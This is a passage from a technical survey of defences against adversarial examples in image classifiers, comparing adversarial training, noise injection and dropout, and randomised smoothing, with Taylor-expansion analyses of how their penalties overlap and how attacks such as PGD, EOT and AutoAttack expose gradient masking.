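# Explicit regularisation, implicit regularisation and randomised smoothing as defences against adversarial examples, and whether they combine

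## Adversarial examples, the three families of defence and what counts as combining

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. Most research concerns image classifiers, which are programs, now usually neural networks, that assign a picture one label from a fixed list. The attacker changes the pixel values by amounts too small for a person to notice, and the label changes. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *A Review of Adversarial Attack and Defense for Classification Methods*, show a photograph of a bagel that a network labels a piano after such a change.

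Researchers have known about adversarial examples in neural networks since 2013, and later attacks have broken many of the defences they proposed. In *Smoothed Inference for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, Nemcovsky, Zheltonozhskii and colleagues (2019) sorted the defences into three families: those that change the training objective, those that add randomness to the network, and those that average the network's answers over many noisy copies of the input. They argued that a designer could use all three together. Whether the benefits add up depends on what one measures and which attacker one tests against.

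Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) explained in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that small changes can do so much damage because there are so many of them. Suppose part of a network computes a weighted sum of n inputs, and the weights have average size m. An attacker who moves every input by ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, shifts the sum by εmn. This shift grows with the number of inputs while the limit on each change stays at ε, so thousands of invisible changes to an image can add up to a large one. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out.

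### Measuring attacks and robustness

A norm measures how large a change is. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any pixel value. The ℓ2 norm is straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The common test bed is CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, each 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers in all. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, the usual ℓ∞ radius on CIFAR-10 is 8/255, or eight of the 255 steps between black and full brightness in a standard image file. *RobustBench* (2020), which describes a public leaderboard of defences, sets that radius, along with 0.5 for ℓ2 attacks on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ℓ∞ attacks on ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs.

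The two CIFAR-10 budgets allow quite different attacks. Changing all 3,072 values by 8/255, the ℓ∞ limit, gives an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget of 0.5. Changing a single value by 0.5 stays within the ℓ2 budget but is about sixteen times the ℓ∞ limit. A robustness result for one norm therefore does not automatically hold for the other.

The threat model is the statement of what the attacker may do. It consists of the norm, the radius and what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows the network's architecture, weights and defence. A black-box attacker sees only outputs, either the score for each class or just the winning label, and may craft an attack on a substitute network and transfer it to the real one. For randomised defences, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, assume a white-box attacker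 who knows the distribution of the random numbers but not the particular draw. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes this as a white box that has partly become a black box.

Papers on these defences report three kinds of accuracy. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the classifier gets right. Robust accuracy is the share it still gets right under a stated attack. Certified accuracy is the share it gets right with a proof that no change within a given radius alters the answer. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, give all three for a network trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. At an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3, its accuracy was 98.38% clean, 93.96% robust and 93.32% certified. The robust figure is an upper bound, since a better attack might lower it, and the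 certified figure is a lower bound, so the true robust accuracy lies between two figures less than a point apart. The network's developers had reported a robust accuracy of 96.38%, which was too high because their attack was too weak. MNIST is an easy case, though, and Croce and Hein noted that provable defences could not yet compete with adversarial training on CIFAR-10 at large radii.

### PGD, EOT and AutoAttack

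The standard white-box attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts at or near the original image x and repeats one update:

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{B(x,\varepsilon)}\Big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y)\big)\Big)$$

Here x^t is the altered image after t steps, y the true label, θ the network's weights and L the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. The gradient ∇L gives the direction in which the loss rises for each pixel value. The attacker moves each value by a small step α in that direction, and the projection Π then returns any value that has moved too far to the allowed region B, the set of images within ε of the original. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, trained a CIFAR-10 network on examples from a seven-step version of this attack, with steps of 2/255 and an ε of 8/255.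 The trained network's accuracy was 56.1% against a single large step, 50.0% against seven small steps and 45.8% against twenty. Accuracy "under PGD" therefore depends on the number of steps and is hard to interpret without it.

Against a stochastic network, one whose weights, activations or connections change at random each time it runs, a single gradient may describe a draw that never comes up again. Expectation over transformation (EOT) deals with this by averaging over k draws ω₁, …, ω_k:

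$$\hat g^{\,t}=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\nabla_x L(\theta,\omega_i,x^{t},y),\qquad x^{t+1}=\Pi_{B(x,\varepsilon)}\big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}(\hat g^{\,t})\big)$$

The method works because the gradient of an average equals the average of the gradients, so with enough random draws the attacker can increase the expected loss rather than the loss on a single draw. Using k draws takes k times the computation. Athalye and colleagues found that ten draws were enough to get useful gradients from a network that randomly turns off some of its units.

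Users of PGD must still choose a step size and a loss, and a poor choice makes a defence look better than it is. Croce and Hein built AutoAttack to remove those choices. It combines four attacks, the first two of which are versions of PGD that set their own step size. One uses the ordinary cross-entropy loss, and the other uses a loss called DLR, which does not depend on the scale of the network's scores. The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest change to the image that flips the label. The fourth, Square Attack, is a black-box random search that uses no gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models from published defences. They found lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported for all but one model, and the drop was more than ten percentage points for 13 of them.

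The version of AutoAttack for randomised defences averages 20 gradients per step in its PGD components, and its Square Attack keeps a change only if it helps on average over 20 runs. It leaves out FAB because FAB returns images right at the boundary between two labels, where new random noise easily undoes the attack. Even so, Buntender, who modified the code in *AutoAttackFix*, objects that AutoAttack decides whether an image is adversarial from one evaluation, which is unreliable when the output varies.

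### Gradient masking

All of these attacks except Square Attack follow gradients, so a developer can defeat them by making the gradient useless without removing the adversarial examples. This is called gradient masking, and it is often unintentional. It can come from discontinuous operations that have no useful gradient, from randomness, or from computations so deep that the gradient vanishes or explodes.

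Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs:

- One-step attacks succeed more often than iterative ones.
- Black-box attacks succeed more often than white-box ones.
- Attacks with no limit on the size of the change still fail on some images.
- Random sampling inside the allowed region finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.
- A larger radius does not bring more successful attacks.

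The black-box sign is perhaps the easiest to use, because a white-box attacker can do anything a black-box attacker can and should never do worse. The network that Mądry and colleagues trained follows the expected order, with 87.3% clean accuracy, 64.2% under a PGD attack transferred from an independently trained copy, and 45.8% under their strongest white-box attack. Thermometer encoding, which replaces each pixel value with a string of ones and zeros, reverses the order of the two attacks. Combined with adversarial training, it had 80% accuracy under its developers' white-box attack but only 67% on transferred examples. In the tests by Croce and Hein, one CIFAR-10 defence kept between 32% and 79% accuracy under the three gradient-based attacks, but the black-box Square Attack alone cut it to 20%.

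Passing these checks is weaker evidence than failing them. *Attacking Adversarial Defences by Smoothing the Loss Landscape* (2022) describes such checks as already required for new stochastic defences. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022), whose targets include noise injection, argues that a defence can pass the checks even when its apparent robustness comes from masking. An adaptive attack, designed for the particular defence, is a more demanding test.

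### The three families

In Nemcovsky and colleagues' classification, explicit regularisation adds a term for robustness to the loss that training minimises. This family includes penalties on large gradients, but the most obvious example is adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the current network at each step and trains it to label the attacked images correctly. Goodfellow and colleagues trained an MNIST network this way, and its error rate on one-step adversarial examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Networks that they trained on images with random noise of the same maximum size still had error rates of 86.2% and 90.4%, so nearly all of the improvement came from using worst-case changes instead of random ones.

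Implicit regularisation adds randomness to the network without changing the written training objective. Nemcovsky and colleagues give variational dropout as an example. A simpler one is ordinary dropout, which sets a random selection of a layer's outputs to zero on each run. The network has to learn to give the right answer despite disturbances that are random rather than chosen by an attacker. Elsewhere in machine learning, "implicit regularisation" usually means the tendency of the training algorithm to favour certain solutions among the many that fit the data equally well. Searches for the term will mostly find work on this tendency, which has no necessary connection with noise or adversarial examples.

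Randomised smoothing acts on the answer. The user makes many copies of the input, adds fresh random noise η to each, runs the base classifier f on all of them and takes the most frequent label:

$$\tilde f(x)=\arg\max_{c}\;P\big(f(x+\eta)=c\big),\qquad \eta\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

The result is the smoothed classifier. Nobody can compute the probability exactly for a large network, so in practice it is estimated from a finite number of noisy copies, M. Some versions average the class probabilities instead of counting votes. With suitable noise and enough copies, smoothing also gives a mathematical guarantee, which is why most earlier work on it concerned certified accuracy. Nemcovsky and colleagues instead used it to raise robust accuracy.

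The families overlap, mainly because noise can be added during training, at test time or both. Ordinary dropout is used only during training. Random resizing and padding of the image, another defence that Li and colleagues review, is used only at test time. The same review covers a "noise layer" that adds Gaussian noise at both stages. Randomised smoothing adds noise at test time, but *Understanding Noise-Augmented Training for Randomized Smoothing* states that, for classifiers, useful performance depends crucially on having trained the base classifier on noisy data. Most smoothed classifiers in the literature have therefore also been trained with noise. For models that predict numbers, *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction* (2026) counts it as an advantage that the base model needs no retraining.

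The families can overlap. In one configuration, Nemcovsky and colleagues set the input noise to zero and took a vote over 512 runs of a network with noisy weights. The vote makes this smoothing, but all the randomness comes from the noisy weights, which belong to implicit regularisation. A useful description of such a system therefore has to say where and when the noise enters and how many runs are averaged, not just name a family.

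### What counts as combining

Nemcovsky and colleagues initially claim only that the effects of the three approaches "do not necessarily line up with or contradict each other", so a designer could use them together. Their later journal version, *Adversarial robustness via noise injection in smoothed models* (Nemcovsky, Zheltonozhskii and colleagues, 2022), proposes the combination and reports better resilience than the baseline. However, a combination can beat the baseline and still be worse than one of its parts.

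A stricter test compares gains over the same baseline under the same attack. In an invented example, an undefended or lightly defended baseline has 50% robust accuracy, defence A alone has 56%, and defence B alone has 54%. Combining A and B could then have several outcomes.

| System | Robust accuracy | Gain over baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 50% | – | – |
| A alone | 56% | +6 points | – |
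| B alone | 54% | +4 points | – |
| A with B, first case | 60% | +10 points | The gains add up |
| A with B, second case | 57% | +7 points | The gains overlap |
| A with B, third case | 55% | +5 points | The defences conflict |

Gains add up when the combined gain is near the sum of the separate ones. They overlap when it is above the best single gain but well below the sum. The defences conflict when it is below the best single gain, even if, as in the third case, the combination still beats the baseline and beats B. Statisticians express the same comparison as an interaction, the combined accuracy minus each single accuracy plus the baseline:

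$$I=R_{AB}-R_A-R_B+R_0$$

This gives 0, −3 and −5 points for the three cases. Scores cannot exceed 100%, so large gains must overlap to some extent whatever the mechanism. For example, if A had reached 80% alone and B 75%, adding their gains in full would require 105%.

The formula uses all four accuracies, but published experiments often leave one out. Researchers usually add components one at a time and credit each with the rise it brings. In the overlapping case, adding A and then B gives accuracies of 50, 56 and 57, so B seems to add one point. Adding B first gives 50, 54 and 57, so B seems to add four. Detecting the overlap requires running both single defences. An experiment that includes every combination is called a factorial design. For three families, each either present or absent, it needs eight systems: the baseline, three single defences, three pairs and the full set.

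Those eight systems should share the same architecture and training data, but each combination should be tuned separately, because a noise level that suits smoothing alone may be too high for a network that already has noisy weights. Clean accuracy should be tracked too, since more noise can lower it while increasing robustness. *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2023) accounts for this by comparing defences at settings that each reduce clean accuracy by about the same amount, one or two percentage points. Using "one attack" should mean giving the attacker the same knowledge and radius for every system, and using EOT wherever there is randomness. Plain PGD is a fair test of a fixed network but too weak for a stochastic one, so a researcher who used it throughout would credit the noise with a gain that came from the weak attack.

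Detecting small differences also requires enough test images. At an accuracy near 50%, the standard error is about half a point on the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 and about 1.6 points on a sample of 1,000. The one-point difference between 56% and 57% would be indistinguishable from sampling error in the smaller sample.

Thermometer encoding shows how much the choice of attack matters, although it is an input transformation and belongs to none of the three families. Under its developers' own attack, the encoding alone kept 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and the encoding with adversarial training kept 80%. Athalye and colleagues then attacked both systems using a smooth approximation in place of the encoding's jumps. Accuracy fell to 0% for the encoding alone and 30% for the combination, while adversarial training without the encoding kept 47%, so the two defences were in conflict. Athalye and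 colleagues attributed this to the developers having trained the combined network against their own weak attack, which never taught it to resist a stronger one.

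## Mathematical analysis: how adversarial training, noise and dropout change the loss

Adversarial training, noise inside the network and randomised smoothing are easier to compare using a Taylor expansion, which approximates the loss near a training image from its value and derivatives at that image. Under this approximation, each kind of training minimises roughly the ordinary loss plus a penalty, and the penalties have a lot in common. Where two methods penalise the same quantity, their benefits should overlap rather than fully add up, because either one leaves less for the other to reduce.

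### Adversarial training as a penalty on the gradient

Adversarial training minimises the highest loss that an attacker can reach within the allowed radius. For a small change δ to the image x,

$$L(x+\delta)\approx L(x)+\delta\cdot\nabla L(x)$$

The attacker wants the last term to be as large as possible. Under an ℓ∞ limit of ε, the best choice is to move every pixel value by ε in whichever direction raises the loss. The loss then rises by ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries, which is the gradient's ℓ1 norm. Under an ℓ2 limit, the best change points straight along the gradient, and the loss rises by ε times the gradient's length. Both are cases of one rule:

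$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}L(x+\delta)\approx L(x)+\varepsilon\,\|\nabla L(x)\|_*$$

Here ‖g‖\* is the dual norm, the largest value of v·g over all vectors v with ‖v‖ ≤ 1. The ℓ1 norm is dual to ℓ∞, and ℓ2 is its own dual. So to first order, adversarial training is ordinary training plus a penalty on the gradient. Developers can also add such a penalty directly, without generating attacks.

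For logistic regression, the simplest two-class model, no approximation is necessary. The model computes a score s = w·x + b, and the loss for a label y of +1 or −1 is log(1 + e^(−ys)). An ℓ∞ attack lowers ys by exactly ε‖w‖₁, so the adversarial loss is

$$\log\!\big(1+e^{\,\varepsilon\|w\|_1-ys}\big)$$

Goodfellow and colleagues compared this with a standard ℓ1 penalty, which adds a multiple of ‖w‖₁ to the loss whatever the image. The adversarial term sits inside the loss, so its effect fades once the model classifies an image with a large margin. Their MNIST networks trained well on attacks with an ε of 0.25, but an ordinary ℓ1 penalty on the first layer with a coefficient of only 0.0025 kept a network's training error above 5%.

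With many classes, a matrix takes the place of the score's gradient. The Jacobian J records how fast each class score changes with each input, and its operator norm is the most that it can stretch an input change of length 1. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*, proved that adversarial training can be equivalent to penalising this norm at the training images. Their theorem concerns networks built from ReLUs, units that pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network f is exactly linear as long as no unit switches on or off. If the whole allowed region lies inside one of these linear pieces, then f(x+δ) − f(x) = Jδ, and

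$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\|f(x+\delta)-f(x)\|=\varepsilon\,\|J\|_{\mathrm{op}}$$

The rest of the proof shows that PGD searches for this maximum in the same way as the power method, a standard procedure that repeatedly multiplies a vector by J and then by its transpose until the vector lines up with the direction J stretches most. The equivalence holds in the limit of very large PGD steps, and for an attack that maximises the distance between the clean and attacked scores, whereas most adversarial training maximises cross-entropy.

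Roth and colleagues also use the theorem to explain why penalising the loss gradient, or training on one-step attacks, protects poorly against iterative attacks. The gradient amounts to a single round of the power method, and one round is usually not enough to find the direction of greatest stretch.

### Gaussian noise as a penalty on curvature

Now suppose that the developer adds Gaussian noise η to each training image, with mean zero and variance σ² for each pixel value. The average loss needs a second-order expansion:

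$$\mathbb E\,L(x+\eta)\approx L(x)+\mathbb E[\eta]\cdot\nabla L(x)+\tfrac12\,\mathbb E\big[\eta^{\top}H\eta\big]=L(x)+\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\operatorname{tr}H$$

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the input. The gradient term disappears because the noise is as likely to push a pixel up as down. The noise on different pixels is independent, so the off-diagonal entries of H also average out, leaving the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries. Random noise therefore raises the average loss only through the curvature of the loss, whereas an attacker exploits the slope.

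A penalty on curvature might seem to have little to do with gradients, but Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, connected the two. For a network with a single output f and squared error ½(f − t)², where t is the target, the noise adds

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\Big[\|\nabla f\|_2^2+(f-t)\operatorname{tr}\nabla^2 f\Big]$$

The part with second derivatives can be negative, so it is poorly suited to direct minimisation. Bishop showed that it vanishes to this order at the minimum, where the network's output equals the average target for each input and the errors f − t average to zero. The remaining part is the squared gradient of the network's output, a Tikhonov regulariser, which is a classical penalty that favours smooth functions. The argument assumes small noise, a large data set and a network flexible enough to reach the best possible function.

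Bishop derived a similar result for cross-entropy. In terms of the score s in a two-class problem, the penalty becomes

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,p(1-p)\,\|\nabla s\|_2^2$$

where p is the predicted probability of the true label. The first-order adversarial penalty for the same model is ε(1−p)‖∇s‖\*. Both penalties shrink when the score responds less to the input, and both fade as the network becomes confident in the right answer.

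### A linear example with 3,072 inputs

The two penalties can still differ enormously in size. Take a linear classifier with as many inputs as a CIFAR-10 image, 3,072, and equal weights whose ℓ2 norm is 1. Each weight is 1/√3072, or about 0.018. An attacker who moves every input by 8/255 in the direction of its weight shifts the score by

$$\frac{8}{255}\times 3072\times\frac{1}{\sqrt{3072}}=\frac{8}{255}\times\sqrt{3072}\approx1.74$$

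If each input instead moves by 8/255 up or down at random, the standard deviation of the shift is 8/255 times the ℓ2 norm of the weights, or about 0.03. The attacker's shift is larger than this by a factor of √3072, roughly 55.

The advantage depends on how the weights are spread out:

| Weights, with ℓ2 norm 1 | Worst shift from changes of 8/255 | Typical shift from random changes of 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
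| Equal on all 3,072 inputs | 1.74 | 0.03 |
| All on one input | 0.03 | 0.03 |

Gaussian noise affects both classifiers equally, so training with it does not favour the second, even though the second is about 55 times less sensitive to an ℓ∞ attack. Adversarial training does favour the second, because it penalises the ℓ1 norm of the weights.

The attack and the noise differ even more in their effect on the loss. If the equal-weight classifier gives an image a score of 3 for the right class, the loss is about 0.049. The attack raises the loss to 0.249. Noise with a standard deviation of 8/255 raises it by about 0.00002 on average, roughly nine thousand times less than the attack does. This fits the MNIST experiment by Goodfellow and colleagues, in which networks trained on images with random noise of the attack's size still misclassified almost nine in ten attacked images.

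Increasing the noise to σ = 0.25 raises the typical shift in the score to 0.25. This is still only a seventh of the shift the attacker can achieve, even though the noise has an ℓ2 length of about 14, compared with 1.74 for the attack.

### Dropout as a penalty that depends on the data

Dropout also has mean zero in its usual form, because the outputs that survive are scaled up to compensate for those set to zero. Unlike Gaussian noise, it disturbs each value in proportion to its size. Wager, Wang and Liang (2013), in *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization*, worked out the consequences for logistic regression when dropout acts on the input features. With dropout probability q, it adds approximately

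$$\frac12\,\frac{q}{1-q}\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\sum_j x_{ij}^2w_j^2$$

where i runs over training examples and j over features. A ridge penalty is a fixed multiple of the sum of squared weights. This one is adaptive, since the charge on each weight depends on how large its feature is and how uncertain the model is when the feature appears. At a predicted probability of 0.5 the factor p(1−p) is 0.25, and at 0.99 it is about 0.01.

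A feature that is usually zero can therefore have a large weight with little penalty, provided it leads to confident predictions when it appears. Wager and colleagues tested this in a simulation with 50 rare but informative features and 1,000 irrelevant ones. On test examples where a rare feature was active, accuracy was 73% with dropout and 66% with a tuned ridge penalty.

This helps with ordinary prediction, but it may not help against an attacker who can switch a rare feature on. Black pixels are an extreme case because their value is already zero. Dropout never changes them, so they add nothing to the penalty, but an attacker can still brighten them. Goodfellow and colleagues reported that dropout does not significantly reduce a network's vulnerability to adversarial examples.

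In deep networks, dropout also has an effect that the expected loss does not capture. Wei, Kakade and Ma (2020), in *The Implicit and Explicit Regularization Effects of Dropout*, call the change in the expected loss dropout's explicit effect. The implicit effect comes from noise in the updates, which arises because the training algorithm normally draws one random dropout pattern per example at each step. To separate the two effects, Wei and colleagues averaged the loss over k patterns per example at each step. This leaves the expected loss unchanged but reduces the variance that dropout adds to the updates by a factor of k, so any effect of k on the trained network must come from the noise.

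The implicit effect did matter for small language models trained on Penn Treebank, a collection of about 890,000 words and symbols. Performance on held-out text got worse as k increased, and recovered when Wei and colleagues added suitable noise back to the updates. Perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, was around 120 without dropout, 84.5 with a formula for the explicit effect alone, 73.0 with formulas for both effects, and 73.8 with ordinary dropout. The implicit effect disappeared on a data set of 103 million tokens, where perplexity was 23.4 with one pattern per step and 23.1 with four.

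Nemcovsky and colleagues classify dropout as implicit regularisation, but much of its effect comes from changing the expected loss, even though that change isn't written as a separate term. The rest of its effect depends on the size of the data set, and Wei and colleagues measured it on text prediction, not robustness. Zhang and Xu (2022), in *Implicit Regularization of Dropout*, found that dropout leads to flatter minima, where the loss changes slowly as the weights change. This is different from flatness with respect to the input, which is what an attacker changes.

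### Noise in hidden layers

Camuto, Willetts and colleagues (2020), in *Explicit Regularisation in Gaussian Noise Injections*, extended the second-order calculation to Gaussian noise in every layer except the last. The expected loss gains the term

$$R=\frac12\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\sigma_k^2\operatorname{tr}\!\big(J_k^{\top}H_{\mathrm{out}}J_k\big)$$

plus a remainder with higher derivatives. K is the number of layers, J_k holds the derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to the values in layer k, and H_out is the Hessian of the loss with respect to those outputs. Layer 0 is the input, so its term is the penalty from ordinary input noise. When Camuto and colleagues trained networks on R in place of noise, the test loss followed almost the same course, which suggests that R captures most of the effect.

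The penalty is uneven across the network. The step from layer k−1 to layer k contributes to k of the terms, one for each earlier place where noise enters. Layers near the output are therefore penalised most, although an attacker changes the input.

Another weakness of adding noise only to hidden layers is that, if the noise is additive, training can lower its penalty without making the network more robust. Doubling the weights and biases of one ReLU layer and halving the weights of the next does not change the network's outputs or its adversarial examples. But additive noise between those layers then has half the effect on the output, so its penalty falls to a quarter. Goodfellow and colleagues saw something similar when they applied adversarial changes to hidden layers, as networks with unbounded units made their hidden values very large. Dropout avoids this problem because its disturbance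 grows with the values it acts on. For additive noise, an input-noise term or a limit on the scale of the hidden layers prevents it.

### Training a smoothed classifier

Smoothing at test time changes no training loss, and a user can apply it to a network that someone else has already trained. The connection with the loss appears when a developer trains the base classifier so that its smoothed version will make fewer errors. This is awkward to do directly, because a majority vote has no useful gradient. Nemcovsky and colleagues argued that training on noisy inputs is a reasonable substitute, in four steps:

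1. They write the smoothed classifier's error on an image as 1 if the true label fails to win the vote and 0 if it wins.
2. They replace this yes-or-no value with one based on the true label's lead, its probability minus that of its closest rival, and treat a negative lead as zero.
3. They exchange the order of averaging over the noise and taking the maximum over labels, and present the result as an upper bound.
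4. Each noisy copy receives exactly one label, so the expression simplifies to the base classifier's average error on noisy copies.

Step 2 is an approximation, because the real error counts a narrow win and a large one equally. Step 3 is wrong as written, because the inequality is reversed. For example, if the base classifier gives noisy copies of an image the true label 40% of the time and one wrong label 60% of the time, the smoothed classifier's error is 1, but the supposed upper bound is 0.6.

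A slightly weaker bound does hold, and needs neither step. If the true label fails to win, some other label is at least as common, so the true label gets at most half of the votes. The base classifier's error on noisy copies is then at least one half, and therefore

$$\text{error of smoothed classifier}\;\le\;2\times\text{average error of base classifier under noise}$$

The practical conclusion still holds, although the bound can be very loose. If 60% of the votes for each image go to the right label, the smoothed classifier makes no errors, but the bound allows an error rate of up to 80%.

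When smoothing averages probabilities instead of counting votes, Jensen's inequality implies that the cross-entropy of the averaged probabilities is at most the average cross-entropy on the noisy copies. Training on noisy images therefore minimises an upper bound on the smoothed classifier's loss, with no factor of two.

Nemcovsky and colleagues apply the same reasoning to noise inside the network by treating the values at a hidden layer as the input to the layers that follow. They also add an adversarial change to some of the noisy training images. The corrected bound covers these attacked images too, because it holds at any image. But it applies only to the particular attacked image, so a stronger attack than the one used in training could still produce a high error. *Understanding Noise-Augmented Training for Randomized Smoothing* describes the exact effect of noisy training on the smoothed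 classifier's risk as unclear, even without an attacker.

### Which combinations should overlap

Adversarial training and noise training should overlap, since both make the scores less sensitive to the input. In the two-class formulas above, halving the score's gradient at a fixed predicted probability halves the adversarial penalty and cuts the noise penalty to a quarter. The noise penalty is therefore much smaller for a network that has already been adversarially trained.

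Adversarial training and noise overlap unevenly, because noise measures average sensitivity over all directions and adversarial training measures it in the worst one. The singular values of J are the amounts by which it stretches its principal directions. Under Gaussian noise, the average squared change in the scores is σ² times the sum of the squared singular values. Under an ℓ2 attack, the worst squared change is ε² times the largest squared singular value. A ten-class network has at most ten nonzero singular values, so if the noise has the same typical length as the attack, the worst squared change with 3,072 input dimensions is between about 307 and 3,072 times the average. Small amounts of noise should therefore add little to adversarial training.

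Stronger noise increases the penalty it adds to the loss but may also lower clean accuracy. Goodfellow and colleagues noted that adversarial training worsens underfitting in a model that already cannot fit its training data well. Adding strong noise to adversarial training could make a small network underfit, and the two defences would then conflict.

*Adversarially Robust Training through Structured Gradient Regularization* (2018) instead changes the shape of the noise. It starts from noise whose correlations between pixels match those of adversarial changes, and turns it into a weighted penalty on the loss gradient. If all of the noise pointed along the gradient, the noise penalty and the penalty for an ℓ2 attacker would both depend on the slope in the steepest direction, although the first would grow with the square of the gradient's length and the second with the length itself. Noise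 training and adversarial training are in this sense two ends of a range, which is another reason to expect them to overlap.

Noise training and smoothing should reinforce each other. Smoothing relies on the base classifier labelling noisy copies of an input correctly, which is what noise training trains it to do, and the bound above links the two. Smoothing a network trained without noise may reduce its accuracy, so the gain from using both could exceed the sum of their separate gains.

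The relation between smoothing and adversarial training is harder to predict. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved that smoothing a two-class linear classifier leaves all its answers unchanged. The noise is symmetric, so a positive score stays positive in more than half of the noisy copies. Smoothing would add nothing to robustness in the 3,072-input example. Any gain from smoothing must come from bends in the base classifier's decision boundary. Roth and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks are considerably closer to linear around the data than normally trained ones, which suggests that the effects of smoothing and adversarial training overlap somewhat here too. This evidence is weak because smoothing usually samples points well beyond the region around the image where anyone has checked that the network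 is nearly linear.

These predictions apply to training and to the average output. Randomness at test time may also hinder an attacker who cannot predict the next random draw, but the expansions do not cover this effect.

### Where the approximations fail

All of the penalties come from derivatives at the training image, and realistic attacks move the image too far for those derivatives to predict the loss accurately. Even in the linear example, at a score of 3, the first-order formula predicts that the attack will raise the loss to 0.131, but the true value is 0.249. Because the classifier is linear, the whole discrepancy comes from the curvature of the loss function.

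The first-order formula is less accurate when the classifier is confident. If the score is 1, a shift of 1.74 changes the label. Multiplying the weights and the score by ten leaves the boundary between the classes unchanged, but the loss at the original image and its gradient fall almost to zero. The formula then predicts an attacked loss of about 0.0008, while the actual attacked loss is 7.4. A penalty on the loss gradient at the training image can therefore become tiny while the adversarial example remains, which is the simplest form of gradient masking. Full adversarial training avoids this particular failure because it evaluates the loss at the attacked image.

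In deep networks the scores are also nonlinear. The CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained was about ten percentage points less accurate against an attack of twenty small steps than against one large step. If the loss had been linear throughout the allowed region, the single step would already have found the worst point. Roth and colleagues found that the linear approximation fit better in their own adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, where it remained good up to about the radius used in training. It was much less accurate for normally trained networks. Adversarial training thus tends to make the loss more linear, as its first-order description assumes, though the results of Mądry and colleagues show that it does not make the loss completely linear.

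The noise expansions have a similar problem with scale. In Cohen and colleagues' smoothing experiments on ImageNet, the best noise level for a certified ℓ2 radius of 0.5 was σ = 0.25. On a 224 by 224 image with three colour channels, the noise typically has an ℓ2 length of about 97, nearly two hundred times the radius. The second derivatives at the original image are a poor guide to a network's behaviour that far away. In a ReLU network, the second derivatives of the scores are zero except where units switch on or off, so they also miss the effect of those switches.

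The expansions seem more accurate for ordinary prediction. Wei and colleagues' formulas matched real dropout at a dropout probability of 0.4, which is not a small disturbance. Wager and colleagues found their quadratic formula accurate for most of training, although it underestimated the penalty for very confident predictions. Camuto and colleagues found that the remainder was smaller than R, but they measured it in networks at or near the start of training. None of these checks involved an attacker. The theory is therefore a reasonable guide to which defences are likely to overlap, but it does not reliably predict how many points of robust accuracy a combination will gain.

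### The bias of the optimiser

Implicit regularisation more often means the optimiser's tendency to reach some solutions rather than others, which can affect robustness even when the developer adds no noise or penalty.

Linear classifiers are the best understood case. *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (Faghri, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) linked the choice of optimiser to the kind of attack the resulting classifier resists. When a linear classifier can separate the training data perfectly, gradient descent tends towards the boundary with the largest ℓ2 distance to the nearest training example, which is also the most robust to ℓ2 attacks on those examples. Coordinate descent, which changes one weight at a time, tends instead towards the boundary that best resists ℓ∞ attacks.

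The same preference for large margins can leave nonlinear networks vulnerable to attack. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) identifies settings in which two-layer ReLU networks end up vulnerable to small ℓ2 changes, although robust networks of the same kind exist. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) proves that when data fall into nearly uncorrelated clusters, training leads to networks that classify new examples well but are easy to attack. The outcome depends on the architecture, however. *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (Min and Vidal, 2024) shows that on similar clustered data, a modified ReLU lets the same training method reach a robust network.

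## Mathematical analysis: when randomness at test time can help

A network that makes a new random draw for every image may be harder to attack, and any benefit adds to that of the training penalties described above. Researchers study this defence as a game between the attacker and the developer.

### Attack and defence as a game

The developer chooses a classifier, including the distribution of any random numbers it uses. The attacker knows this distribution and picks a changed image x′ within the radius ε. Only then does the classifier make its draw h and give a label. The developer's expected loss is the adversarial risk:

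$$R=\mathbb E_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon}P_h\big(h(x')\ne y\big)\Big]$$

This is one minus the expected robust accuracy. Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023) use this formulation in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, and note that an attacker's task is easier if they get several independent attempts and need only one error.

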